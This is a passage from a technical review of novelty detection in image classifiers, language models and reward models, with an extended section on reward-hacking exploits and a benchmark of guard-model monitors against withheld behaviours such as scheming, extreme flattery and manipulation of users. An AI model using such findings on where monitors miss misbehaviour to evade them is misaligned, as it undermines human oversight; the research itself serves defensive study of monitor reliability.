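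The distance-based remedy is also somewhat circular. Van Amersfoort and colleagues explain that distance is measured between features because distance between raw images means little, but the constraint then ties the features back to the distance between raw images. Jimenez and Katzfuss avoid this by stating the condition with a distance that reflects differences in meaning, which leaves open where such a distance would come from. For text, the most plausible source is another network's features, such as those of a language model without preference training. But if a distance reliably placed exploits far from good answers, one could use it to detect them directly, without making the reward model imitate it.

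## Medical-image classifiers and a second, pretrained network

A classifier trained only on microscope images of colon tissue can fail to flag a handwritten digit as novel. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation and test a remedy, which is to measure novelty in a second network not tuned to the task. This remedy could also be tried on a reward model.

They used eleven datasets that each contain one kind of image, such as colon tissue, satellite photographs, rocks or yoga poses, and withheld a third of the classes in each from training. They tested detectors on the withheld classes and on images from other domains, including digits, house numbers, textures and chest X-rays. Their main measure is FPR95, here the share of familiar images that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 percent of the novel ones. Random guessing gives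 an FPR95 of 95 percent.

One detector used the classifier's confidence, which is its highest output probability. In a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on colon tissue, the FPR95 was 38.2 percent for digits and 96.1 percent for textures. The average over all the outside datasets was 53.0 percent, but this figure appears in the paper's abstract as the result for digits alone. In the satellite classifier, images from other domains, such as digits and house numbers, were harder to detect on the whole than withheld types of land use, with an FPR95 of 49.8 percent compared with 41.3 percent.

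### Why training might discard what all the images share

Every image in the colon dataset shows stained tissue under a microscope. Because this fact does not help distinguish tissue types, training does not push the network to represent it. Yang and colleagues formalize this observation as a theorem about mutual information $I(u;v)$, the average number of bits by which knowing $v$ reduces uncertainty about $u$. The entropy $H(u)$ is the total uncertainty about $u$.

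They divide an image $x$ into class features $x_y$, which determine its label $y$, and domain features $x_d$, which determine what kind of image it is. They assume that the two are statistically independent. An embedding $z$ is sufficient if $I(x;y \mid z) = 0$, so that someone who knows $z$ would learn nothing more about the label from the image itself. An exact copy of the image is sufficient but wasteful. A sufficient embedding is minimal if one can compute it from any other sufficient embedding, which means that it contains only what they all have in common. The theorem treats training as a search for such an embedding, using the loss

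$$\mathcal{L} = I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y),$$

which charges for information about the image and gives credit for information about the label.

All sufficient embeddings contain the same information about the label, so the second term is the same for all of them. Since the network computes $z$ from $x$ without randomness, $I(x;z)$ equals $H(z)$, and the best sufficient embedding is the one with the lowest entropy. Its entropy must be at least $H(y)$ to determine the label. With six equally common tissue types, that is $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits, which an embedding with one value per type achieves. This embedding depends only on $x_y$, which is independent of $x_d$, so $I(x_d;z) = 0$. If the embedding also recorded whether the stain was light or dark, and both were equally likely in every tissue type, its entropy would be 3.58 bits and its loss would be higher.

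An embedding with one value per class loses every difference between images of the same class, which is far more than the domain features. The theorem also covers only images like those in training. A network could give every tissue image the value for its class and still map a digit to a value far from all of them, because digits never contribute to the training loss. Concluding that digits are mapped close to the tissue images requires a further assumption about how the network treats inputs unlike its training data.

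*Beyond the Class Subspace*, a follow-up by the same group, supplies such an assumption for a linear network whose training penalizes large weights. Weights on directions unrelated to the label add to the penalty without improving the predictions, so training removes them. Because the network is linear, it ignores those directions in every input, including digits. Deep networks are not linear, so this is only an analogy for them.

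Independence is a poor assumption for preference data. In the earlier example, the embedding kept only how well supported a response sounds, but it still carried about 1.2 bits of information on the response's correctness because the two properties were strongly correlated. A reward model's embedding could therefore be informative about correctness across the training data and still be useless for detecting exploits that break the correlation.

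### Whether trained networks compress this much

The theorem's other main assumption is full compression, and the evidence on compression in trained networks is mixed. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun, 2023) describes the results for supervised networks as inconsistent. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) calculated mutual information exactly in networks with low-precision activations and found no compression in hidden layers that use ReLU, the activation function in a standard ResNet. But *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2019 study in which ReLU networks did compress when their inputs contained information irrelevant to the task, as the colon images do.

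Part of the disagreement is about measurement. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that the true mutual information between a deterministic network's input and its activations is uninformative, since with continuous inputs it is typically infinite. This is because a number with unlimited precision can encode any amount of detail. Researchers therefore round the activations before measuring, and the apparent compression largely reflects embeddings clustering together. This clustering can make a distance-based detector fail even when no information has been lost in the strict sense.

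Clustering is easier to measure. In the colon classifier from *Beyond the Class Subspace*, the embedding has 2,048 dimensions, but its variance is spread over the equivalent of about five. Differences between images of the same tissue type account for only 0.9 percent of that variance. For rocks, whose photographs vary much more within each class, the variance is spread over the equivalent of 308 dimensions, and differences within classes account for 89.5 percent of it.

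Even the most collapsed networks retained some information about the domain. In 28 of the 30 training runs on the six most affected datasets, images from other domains had larger components outside the main class directions than familiar images did. The domain feature therefore seems to be faint rather than absent, and the Mahalanobis distance can amplify it.

Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which derives a minimum error rate from mutual information, to extend their argument to partial compression. Let $d$ record whether an image is familiar or from another domain, with both equally common, and let $e$ be the detector's error rate. The inequality then becomes

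$$H_b(e) \ge 1 - I(d;z), \qquad H_b(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e).$$

If the embedding carries 0.1 bits about the domain, any detector that uses it errs at least 32 percent of the time. With 0.5 bits the minimum error rate is 11 percent, and with 0.9 bits it is 1.3 percent. A network can therefore retain some information about the domain and still be unreliable at detecting foreign images.

However, frequent errors do not prove that the information is missing, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. For example, in their ResNet trained on kidney tissue, the confidence detector had an FPR95 of 76.6 percent on images from other domains, which by Fano's inequality requires only about 0.02 bits of information about the domain. The Mahalanobis distance in the same network's features had an FPR95 of 3.8 percent, which requires at least 0.74 of the possible 1 bit. The features therefore retained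 most of the information after training, but confidence was a poor way to extract it.

### A pretrained filter in front of the classifier

The proposed remedy is a two-stage detector. The first stage uses a small, frozen version of DINOv2, which is not trained on the tissue images. It computes the new image's DINOv2 embedding and its distance to the 50th-nearest training image. If this distance exceeds a threshold that 99 percent of the training images fall below, the detector rejects the image as coming from another domain. Otherwise, the second stage applies an ordinary novelty detector to the fine-tuned classifier's features. Yang and colleagues chose this arrangement over averaging the two networks' scores because each network would weaken the average on the kind of novelty it detects poorly.

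The table gives their average FPR95 over ten datasets, leaving out rocks. "Nearest neighbours" means the distance to nearby training embeddings.

| Detector | Withheld classes (%) | Other domains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen DINOv2, nearest neighbours | 79.7 | 0.9 |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2, nearest neighbours | 61.9 | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuned ResNet, confidence | 61.8 | 38.9 |
| Fine-tuned ResNet, nearest neighbours | 64.4 | 25.8 |
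| Fine-tuned ResNet, Mahalanobis | 59.9 | 16.2 |
| DINOv2 filter, then nearest neighbours in ResNet | 64.3 | 2.5 |
| DINOv2 filter, then Mahalanobis in ResNet | 60.0 | 11.8 |

The comparison between frozen and fine-tuned DINOv2 is the most relevant to reward models because it applies the same kind of detector to the same network before and after tuning. Tuning made withheld classes easier to detect and inputs from other domains much harder to detect. This may explain why Ren and colleagues found that fine-tuning helped their vision transformer so much. Their novel images, like the familiar ones, were photographs of everyday objects, so their test was more like detecting withheld classes than detecting other domains.

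Adding the filter cut the nearest-neighbour error on other domains from 25.8 to 2.5 percent and left the error on withheld classes almost unchanged. The error on other domains fell in all five random splits of every dataset. With the Mahalanobis distance as the second stage, however, it was still 11.8 percent. This is odd, because the filter rejects images from other domains before they reach the second stage, so the choice of second detector should matter very little.

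DINOv2 may have trained on images much like the digits and photographs in the test. Yang and colleagues therefore included chest X-rays, which they regard as unfamiliar to DINOv2. Frozen DINOv2 features separated the X-rays from colon tissue with an FPR95 of 0.1 percent, but this was not a demanding test, because the classifier's confidence already achieved 3.3 percent on the same pair.

The filter also depends on the training data being fairly uniform. The rock dataset includes a photograph of a marble countertop in a kitchen, and outliers like this raised the distance threshold to about 1.78, compared with 0.47 for colon tissue. With the ResNet and nearest neighbours as the second stage, the error on other domains was 52.5 percent. Lowering the threshold to cover 98 percent of the training images instead of 99 reduced this to 27.9 percent but caused more false alarms. Preference data mix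 code, poems and medical questions, so they are probably more like the rock photographs than the colon slides. A few odd training responses could raise the threshold so far that the filter would miss most exploits.

A detector can also work without running a second network on every input. *Beyond the Class Subspace* trains the classifier to predict DINOv2's features along with the labels, after removing from those features the directions that separate the classes. Across eight datasets, this lowered the Mahalanobis detector's FPR95 in a ResNet from 25.6 to 13.9 percent on other domains and from 70.1 to 59.1 percent on withheld classes. Frozen DINOv2 features still did far better on other domains, at 1.1 percent.

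### Unfamiliar classes within a familiar domain

None of these methods is good at detecting withheld classes. Even the method with the lowest average in the table flags 59.9 percent of familiar images when it catches 95 percent of those from unfamiliar classes. This is the more worrying weakness for reward models, because a fluent answer with a new kind of error is more like an unfamiliar type of tissue than an image from another domain. Gibberish or a sudden change of language is closer to the image from another domain.

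Features learned without the task's labels can also fail to reveal novel inputs. In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) prove a mirror image of the later theorem, showing that a fully compressed embedding drops the features that define the labels if the pretraining task doesn't need them. They tested this on photographs of faces, with some facial expressions withheld. One network had learned, without labels, to match altered copies of the same photograph, which it can do using features of the face other than its expression. The Mahalanobis distance in its features detected the withheld expressions with an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.71 for the confidence of a classifier trained on expression labels.

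The results of pretraining on captioned images varied widely by subject. One version of a detector built this way reached an AUROC of 0.81 for withheld car models and 0.85 for withheld dishes, compared with 0.69 and 0.79 for the label-trained classifier. On facial expressions, the best version reached only 0.59. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the captions, which often name car models and dishes but use words like "angry" for many things other than faces.

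A general pretrained network can lack specialist knowledge in the same way. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) tested DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, on medical images. It did well on chest X-rays, but at detecting tumours in tissue slides it performed only about as well as an ordinary ResNet-50 and much worse than networks pretrained on pathology images. A pathology network might therefore provide a better second feature space for colon tissue than a general one.

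The choice of distance matters here too, and accounts for some of the failure on unfamiliar classes. On withheld colon tissue types, nearest-neighbour distance in frozen DINOv2 features had an FPR95 of 67.4 percent, while the Mahalanobis distance in *Beyond the Class Subspace* had an FPR95 of 100 percent in features from the same pretrained network.

### How much depends on the pretrained network

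Detection with a second network depends heavily on which network is chosen, as Janiak and colleagues show. They applied the Mahalanobis detector to 22 pretrained vision models, some of them fine-tuned on ImageNet, with ImageNet as the familiar data and five collections of novel images. The models' average FPR95 ranged from 25.3 to 56.5 percent. DINOv2 without further tuning had an FPR95 of 1.4 percent on the species photographs of iNaturalist but 77.3 percent on SSB-Hard, whose categories closely resemble ImageNet's. The lowest FPR95 any model achieved on SSB-Hard was 58.3 percent.

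They relate the differences between models to two properties of the familiar embeddings. The first is local intrinsic dimensionality, which estimates how many independent directions the data vary in around a typical point, based on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius multiplies that number by four on a flat sheet and by 1,024 in ten dimensions. The second property is how steeply the variance within a class falls from the direction where it is largest to the direction where it is smallest.

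Models with a lower product of the two measures tended to detect novel images better. Steepness plausibly affects the detector because dividing by very unequal variances makes a familiar image's score depend heavily on the directions in which it deviates. Scores for familiar images then spread out and overlap with those for novel ones. Janiak and colleagues see the local dimensionality as compensating for this, because a novel image can differ from familiar ones in more ways where the data vary in more directions locally, and the classes then need not be so compact.

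They also tried to improve the geometry without retraining, by replacing each embedding $z$ with $z/\|z\|^{\beta}$, which keeps its direction but changes its length. A $\beta$ of 0 leaves the embedding unchanged, and a $\beta$ of 1 gives every embedding a length of 1. When they used the product to choose $\beta$ for each model from familiar images alone, the average FPR95 over 21 models fell from 40.4 to 37.2 percent. Setting $\beta$ to 1 for every model did almost as well, at 37.6 percent, and DINOv2 did not improve.

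The product is also hard to interpret as a cause, because low values accompany good detection across models, but within a single model their rule usually picks the $\beta$ at which the product is highest. Like the measurements for choosing an earlier layer, the product cannot show whether the features capture a particular kind of novelty.

A detector that checks the two feature spaces separately may miss an exploit even if the second network contains the missing feature. Suppose a reward model's embedding keeps only how well supported a response sounds, and a pretrained network's embedding keeps only how correct it is. The earlier exploit at (2, −2) is then two standard deviations from the mean in each space. Both stages accept it because this is within the range that contains 99 percent of the training responses. Its Mahalanobis distance over the two embeddings together is still 8.94.

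## Language models before and after fine-tuning

A reward model is a fine-tuned language model, so the pretrained network it came from is an obvious candidate for the second feature space. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, measured novelty in a language model's features before, during and after fine-tuning. At the time, researchers usually fine-tuned the network on the familiar texts before building the detector on it. The study found that the network without fine-tuning was much better than the fine-tuned one at recognizing text from another domain, but much worse at recognizing a new topic within a familiar domain.

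### The comparison

The network was RoBERTa-base, which has about 125 million parameters and was pretrained to fill in missing words. Uppaal and colleagues used two distances: the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, and the distance to the nearest training text after scaling every embedding to length 1. Computing either distance requires a collection of familiar texts but doesn't change the network's weights.

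For the fine-tuned versions, they trained all the layers to classify the familiar texts, going through the data ten times (ten epochs). One version used cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. Another first spent three epochs filling in missing words in the familiar texts, then switched to cross-entropy. The last combined cross-entropy with a contrastive loss, which for a single text $i$ is

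$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{j \in S_i} \log q_{ij}, \qquad q_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{z_i \cdot z_k/\tau}}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the embedding of text $i$ scaled to length 1, $S_i$ is the set of texts with the same label as text $i$, $k$ runs over all the texts in the comparison, and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss falls when texts with the same label move together and texts with different labels move apart, so minimizing it directly pushes the network to drop differences within a class.

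In seven of the nine tests, the familiar texts were posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions on twenty topics. The novel texts came from other datasets, such as film reviews, image captions and requests to a digital assistant. The eighth test used film reviews as the familiar texts and single sentences about films as the novel ones. Both sets were labelled positive or negative. For the ninth, Uppaal and colleagues split news items by topic and withheld some topics, including sports, food and travel, from training.

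The table gives FPR95 for the Mahalanobis distance. FPR95 here means the share of novel texts classified as familiar when the threshold accepts 95 percent of familiar ones. RTE is a dataset for judging whether one statement follows from another.

| Familiar texts | Novel texts | Pretrained (%) | Best of the three fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | RTE | 0 | 24.8 |
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews | 1.2 | 15.0 |
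| Film reviews | Sentences about films | 0.4 | 61.8 |
| News on some topics | News on other topics | 93.9 | 46.7 |

In the other five newsgroup tests, the pretrained network's FPR95 was 0, while the best fine-tuned version's ranged from 8.7 to 21.9 percent. Fine-tuning weakened the signal but did not remove it. On RTE, the best fine-tuned version still had an AUROC of 0.952.

On withheld news topics, the pretrained network performed little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.550. This was partly due to the distance measure used, since the distance to the nearest training text gave 0.816 with the same pretrained features. Fine-tuning raised the latter figure to 0.925, and the tuned network did better than the pretrained one with either measure.

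### What changed during training

Detection of other domains got worse as training went on. In the version that began with training to fill in missing words, accuracy on newsgroup topics rose from 80.7 percent after one epoch to 86.1 percent after ten, while the AUROC for detecting RTE fell from 0.955 to 0.919. Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping early as a compromise, but on this pair most of the increase in FPR95 came in the first epoch, when it rose from 0 to 23.9 percent. It reached 35.2 percent after nine more.

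Stopping early looks much better in the film test. Between the first and tenth epochs, the same version's accuracy rose only from 94.0 to 94.3 percent, while its detection became much worse, with FPR95 rising from 16.6 to 68.3 percent.

Before fine-tuning, the average embeddings of any two newsgroup topics were about 1.5 degrees apart. The whole collection formed one tight cluster, and RTE formed another. After ten epochs of fine-tuning with cross-entropy, the topic averages were about 92 degrees apart, and each topic had its own cluster. Novel texts tended to land in the gaps between the topics they most resembled. This is milder than the collapse of dogs onto cats, because familiar texts rarely fall in those gaps.

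The separate clusters helped with news items. In the pretrained network, familiar and withheld topics overlapped heavily in a single cluster because they shared a source and style. Training on topic labels presumably taught the network to represent topic in general, including topics it had not seen. In the film test, both datasets had the same labels, so training on them did not require the network to represent the difference between full reviews and single sentences. Frozen and fine-tuned DINOv2 showed the same trade-off on images.

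Uppaal and colleagues also kept the pretrained features fixed and trained only a new output layer on the newsgroup posts. Accuracy reached only about 61 percent after 100 epochs, compared with 86 percent after ten epochs of training the whole network. A reward model may likewise be less accurate if its developer freezes its features.

### An easier test than it looks

Some of the near-perfect results may have a simple explanation. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) repeated several of the newsgroup tests with two larger language models, Llama 2 and Mistral. One baseline treated a text as novel if the model gave it a low probability. With film sentences as the novel texts, Llama 2's AUROC was 0.008, which means that the baseline rated the newsgroup text as more novel than the film sentence in nearly every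 pair. Reversing the ranking would have given 0.992, so probability alone was enough to separate the two kinds of text almost perfectly.

They attribute this to length. Newsgroup posts are much longer than the film sentences, and a long text has a lower total probability because the model multiplies in another probability for every word. A rule that flagged short texts might therefore have done about as well as the pretrained embeddings on this pair. Length is a less likely explanation for the full film reviews, where the reversed ranking would have scored only 0.245.

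One detector divides a text's probability under the pretrained model by its probability under a copy fine-tuned to predict the familiar texts. The division cancels much of the effect of text length, and the AUROC was at least 0.995 on repeats of earlier newsgroup tests. On CLINC150, a set of requests to a digital assistant in 150 categories, with unsupported requests as the novel texts, the best ratio had an AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.982 for the Mahalanobis distance in a network trained on the category labels. A reward model no longer predicts words, so to use this ratio a developer would need to fine-tune another language model on the familiar responses.

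### Larger models and other ways of tuning

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, repeated the comparison on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Without fine-tuning, the Mahalanobis distance detected a change of domain with an AUROC above 0.99 at every model size. To test detection of new classes within a domain, they withheld half of the banking categories in CLINC150. The AUROC was 0.896 for the smallest model and 0.951 for the largest. Fine-tuning the smallest model raised its AUROC to 0.958, about the same improvement as using a model nine times larger.

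Fine-tuning also barely affected domain detection. With newsgroup posts as the familiar texts, the 7-billion-parameter model's AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.995. But Liu and colleagues had changed the tuning method as well as the model. They trained the model to generate the class name as text, a task close to pretraining, and they trained small added matrices instead of the original weights.

Replacing the word-predicting layer with a classifier brought back the decline that Uppaal and colleagues had found, especially in distance-based detection. This comparison used only one familiar dataset, but it is the more relevant one for reward models, which also replace the word-predicting layer with a new output. Reward models learn from pairs of responses instead of class labels, and the experiment doesn't show whether that makes the decline smaller or larger.

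More recent work has mainly studied frozen networks. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) fitted a single mean and covariance, without labels, to the features of Qwen3 language models. On CLINC150, the AUROC rose from 0.856 with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.903 with 4 billion. The best fine-tuned detector they compared scored 0.821, but it used BERT, a much older and smaller network, so the difference doesn't show how fine-tuning would affect Qwen3. Size did not always help. When film sentences were the familiar texts and other datasets were the novel ones, the largest Qwen3 model scored 0.951, below frozen BERT's 0.965.

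Fine-tuning can damage or improve the detection of novel texts, depending on the case. *Trust The Typical* (2026) describes a paradox in which tasks require fine-tuning, but fine-tuning damages the geometry that detection requires. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, repeats the conclusion of Liu and colleagues that fine-tuning can improve detection. The damage appears when a network learns to classify and the novel texts come from another domain. The improvement appears mainly when the novel texts belong to new classes within the same domain.

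### The same prompts with different responses

The tests with new domains give little evidence about whether pretrained features would reveal exploits, because exploits usually answer the same prompts as good responses. Even the withheld news topics are an imperfect comparison, since articles about sport and politics differ in most of their vocabulary, while a correct answer and a subtly false one may share nearly every word.

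In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, a language model, to classify conversations as safe or unsafe, using prompts from a well-known collection of human preference data. Such a classifier is called a guard model. They then tested it on seven kinds of bad behaviour that they had kept out of its training data. Three of these paired familiar kinds of prompt with new kinds of response: scheming, extreme flattery, and attempts to control the user.

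They added a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance to the guard model's score and set the threshold to flag only 1 percent of familiar safe conversations. They measured the distance in the features of either the guard model or the pretrained model it came from. Another version replaced the distance with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, computed with a model tuned on the safe conversations. The table gives the percentage of bad conversations each version caught.

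| Detector | Scheming | Flattery | Controlling | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 37.1 | 49.9 | 82.7 | 31.3 |
| With distance in pretrained features | 37.3 | 51.1 | 83.8 | 32.1 |
| With distance in the guard model's features | 47.7 | 53.8 | 87.8 | 38.1 |
| With perplexity | 45.7 | 58.6 | 88.1 | 36.3 |

The pretrained features added almost nothing, and the fine-tuned features did better on all three kinds of response. This suggests that moving a reward model's detector to the pretrained network is not enough to repair it. It is also consistent with the news test, in which fine-tuning made new topics within a familiar domain easier to detect.

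The result depends on which tokens the features come from, though. The figures in the table use features from the last token, which the guard model's output layer also uses. When Feng and colleagues averaged the features over all tokens, both networks averaged about 32 percent over the seven behaviours. They suggest that the guard model's training concentrates information about safety at the last token. A pretrained model has had no such training and uses its last token mainly to predict the next word, so the features there may not summarise the conversation well.

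The test also can't show how well the pretrained distance works alone. Feng and colleagues gave each distance the largest weight that did not reduce detection of familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. A noisy distance gets a small weight under this rule, so it can add little even if it contains useful information.

A more important difference from reward models is that the guard model's labels trained it to separate harmful conversations from harmless ones. The withheld behaviours were also harmful, so this training was roughly suited to detecting them. If human raters had preferred flattering answers, training a reward model on their choices would not have particularly encouraged it to separate deserved praise from undeserved praise.

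Feng and colleagues suspect some collapse in their guard models. They plotted the two main directions of variation in the features of a larger guard model, based on Qwen2.5-32B, and found that familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. The flattering and controlling responses lay along the same line, and Feng and colleagues suggest that the network had merged distinctions that its training did not require. They add that the distance helped most with behaviours far from the line, though this is true only of relative improvement. Detection of insecure code, which lay far from the line, rose from 0 to 3.2 percent, while detection of flattery rose from 55.7 to 62.2 percent.

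A final test used harmless conversations translated into Swahili. The Gemma guard model, using the distance in its own features, flagged 98.4 percent of them, although its threshold was set to flag only 1 percent of familiar safe conversations. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the data used to fit the distance cut the figure to 7.6 percent. The same distance had raised detection of extreme flattery by only 3.9 percentage points, so the detector reacted far more strongly to a harmless change of language than to bad answers to familiar kinds of prompt.

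## What reward models respond to and what they ignore

Unlike the guard model, a reward model learns from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, and this affects which features training favours.

### Features that cancel

Suppose that a reward model's score is the sum of a part that depends on the prompt and the response, $s(x,y)$, and a part that depends on the prompt alone, $b(x)$. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt:

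$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l) = \big[s(x,y_w)+b(x)\big]-\big[s(x,y_l)+b(x)\big] = s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l).$$

The loss depends on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so any part of the score that depends only on the prompt cancels. A network could add 10 to the score of every answer about tax and subtract 10 from every answer about medicine without changing its loss. Features that the two responses share cancel in the same way. If an entry of the embedding has the same value for both responses, it adds the same amount to both scores, so the loss on that pair doesn't depend on the weight on that entry.

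This matters for novelty detection because the feature that would reveal a novel response may be one that all the training responses share. If both responses in every training pair were sincere attempts at the task, sincerity never helped the reward model predict which one was preferred, just as the presence of stained tissue never helped the colon classifier label an image. A response that only pretends to do the task would then differ from the training data in a feature that training did not require the reward model to keep.

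This is an argument about incentives, not a measurement, and the incentive is weaker than it may look. The prompt still matters wherever it affects which response is better. For example, the answer "12" is right for one sum and wrong for another, so the network has to represent the sum. Preference training also doesn't remove a feature merely because preferences never use it. A pretrained network already represents many such features, and they survive unless something shrinks them, such as the penalty on large weights in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, or other changes to the network overwrite them.

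Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, quantify part of the incentive. They compare a reward model's loss with the lowest loss that any predictor of the raters' choices could reach, and split the excess into two parts. One part, the embedding loss, comes from responses that share an embedding although raters treat them differently. Responses with the same embedding get the same score, so the model predicts that raters will split evenly between them. If raters choose one of them 90 percent of the time, this error adds 0.37 to the loss per comparison. For scale, guessing on every comparison gives a loss of 0.69. If raters choose it 55 percent of the time, the error adds 0.005. If they split evenly, and also rate the two responses alike against every other response, it adds nothing. So a network can give an exploit the same embedding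 as a good answer without increasing this loss, provided that raters could not tell them apart.

The other part arises because the pooled preferences of many raters can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can represent such a cycle, and Dong and colleagues show that a finer embedding can expose more of them. But this is a poor reason to expect reward models to lose features, because a score computed from a finer embedding need not depend on the extra detail.

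### Removing and altering the question

Changing a reward model's input and watching the score can show what the model uses. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this with reward models for mathematics in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. According to the paper, such models learn from labels marking solutions as correct or incorrect, not from preference pairs. The prompt's part of the score therefore does not cancel, as it does when two responses to the same prompt are compared, and a question's difficulty helps predict whether a solution is wrong. If even these models ignored the question, models trained on comparisons would probably ignore it too.

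In one study, researchers sampled 32 solutions to each question in four sets of problems, then measured how much a small Skywork reward model's score changed when they deleted parts of the input. Deleting the question changed the score least. Deleting the first half of the solution's steps generally had a larger effect, and deleting the second half often had a larger one still. Deleting every step and leaving only the final answer changed the score most.

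Making the question wrong changed scores more than removing it did. Pairing each solution with a different question had a moderate effect, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones had a larger effect, especially on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

The model's ranking of several solutions to the same question followed a similar pattern. It stayed closest to the original when the question was missing, changed much more when the first half of the steps was missing, and changed noticeably when the question was wrong. Xu and colleagues then had reward models pick the best of several solutions. The table gives the percentage of correct picks, averaged over four problem collections. "Process" models score each step of a solution, and "outcome" models score only the whole.

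| Reward model | One solution, no picking | Intact input | No question | No first half | No second half | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B process, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.5 | 64.6 | 65.4 |
| Llama 8B outcome, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B process, best of 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 30.8 | 29.7 | 23.2 |

Picking solutions with the Skywork model improves on a single solution by only about two points, so its row is weak evidence. The Llama models are more informative. Without the question, they lose about a quarter of their gain over a single solution, and with the wrong question, they do slightly worse than a single solution.

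Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models judge whether a solution is coherent instead of whether it follows from the question, but this seems too strong, because a model that ignored the question would not be affected by a wrong one. A more modest reading is that deleting the question removes little information, since a worked solution repeats most of what the question contained, including its numbers, while a wrong question contradicts the solution. These models do appear to check the solution against the question when both are present.

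### Ignored features and lost ones

Even if the score had not changed at all, a novelty detector might still have worked. The score is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, so an embedding with 4,096 entries can change in 4,095 independent directions without changing the score. Any change in the score means that the embedding changed, but the converse does not hold. A solution without its question might score the same as before while its embedding lies far from every training example, in which case the Mahalanobis distance would flag it.

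A feature has no effect on the score when the output layer gives it no weight, but it is lost from the embedding only when responses that differ in it get the same embedding. Only the second kind of loss prevents a detector from using the feature. The two are easy to confuse because accounts of reward hacking mostly describe scores. For example, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes reward hacking partly to the compression of human objectives into a simpler signal, under which a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same score. Any single-number score gives many different responses the same value, so one has to compare the embeddings of the proof and the fabrication to find out whether the difference is also lost to the detector.

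### What a linear classifier can read

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called MRMBench. The method is to freeze a reward model and train a linear classifier on its last-token embedding to predict a response's harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity or verbosity. The labels come from existing datasets, with roughly 10,000 to 15,000 training examples and about 1,000 test examples for each property. In the easier version, each property has two possible labels.

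The benchmark also includes language models that had not been turned into reward models. The table gives the classifier's accuracy for two of them, each paired with a reward model built on it (FsfairX and GPM). The last column is an estimate, explained below, of the accuracy a classifier would reach by giving every response the same label.

| Property | LLaMA 3 8B (%) | FsfairX, built on it (%) | LLaMA 3.1 8B (%) | GPM, built on it (%) | Constant guess, inferred (%) |
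|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 77.1 | 83.2 | 80.4 | 90.9 | 54.5 |
| Helpfulness | 63.2 | 66.0 | 66.3 | 71.1 | 71.7 |
| Correctness | 61.8 | 69.8 | 69.4 | 72.6 | 74.5 |
| Coherence | 62.8 | 68.8 | 67.0 | 69.9 | 72.6 |
| Complexity | 87.6 | 90.8 | 89.1 | 91.1 | 90.9 |
| Verbosity | 78.3 | 79.5 | 79.1 | 82.2 | 82.2 |

Accuracy rose on all six properties, including correctness, in both pairs. Taken at face value, this counts against the objection from feature collapse, because preference training seems to have made the properties easier to read.

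The last column weakens that conclusion. Three other reward models on the benchmark had the same 54.5 percent accuracy on harmlessness. Two of them, built on different networks of 2 and 3 billion parameters, also had identical or nearly identical accuracies on the other five properties. This is hard to explain unless the classifiers gave every response the most common label. If so, all four models in the table did worse on correctness than a constant guess would have, and only two reward models on the whole list did better, with 75.6 and 77.2 percent. A classifier can score below a constant guess and still be using real information, but a rise from 61.8 to 69.8 percent may mean only that it chose the more common label more often. Preference training did make harmlessness easier to read, and that is the only property on which the classifiers clearly did better than guessing.

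The three models that scored 54.5 percent may have lost a feature, since the language models of similar size on the list scored between 68.7 and 78.1 percent on harmlessness. But the classifiers made only one pass over the training data, and a classifier that always makes the same guess may simply have failed to train. Trying again with a better-tuned classifier would help to distinguish between these explanations.

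Huo and colleagues also tried earlier layers in two reward models and found that the last layer gave the best accuracy. Jimenez and Katzfuss proposed measuring novelty in an earlier layer of image classifiers. The result from Huo and colleagues suggests that this may work less well in reward models, at least when the novelty concerns properties that preference training brings out.

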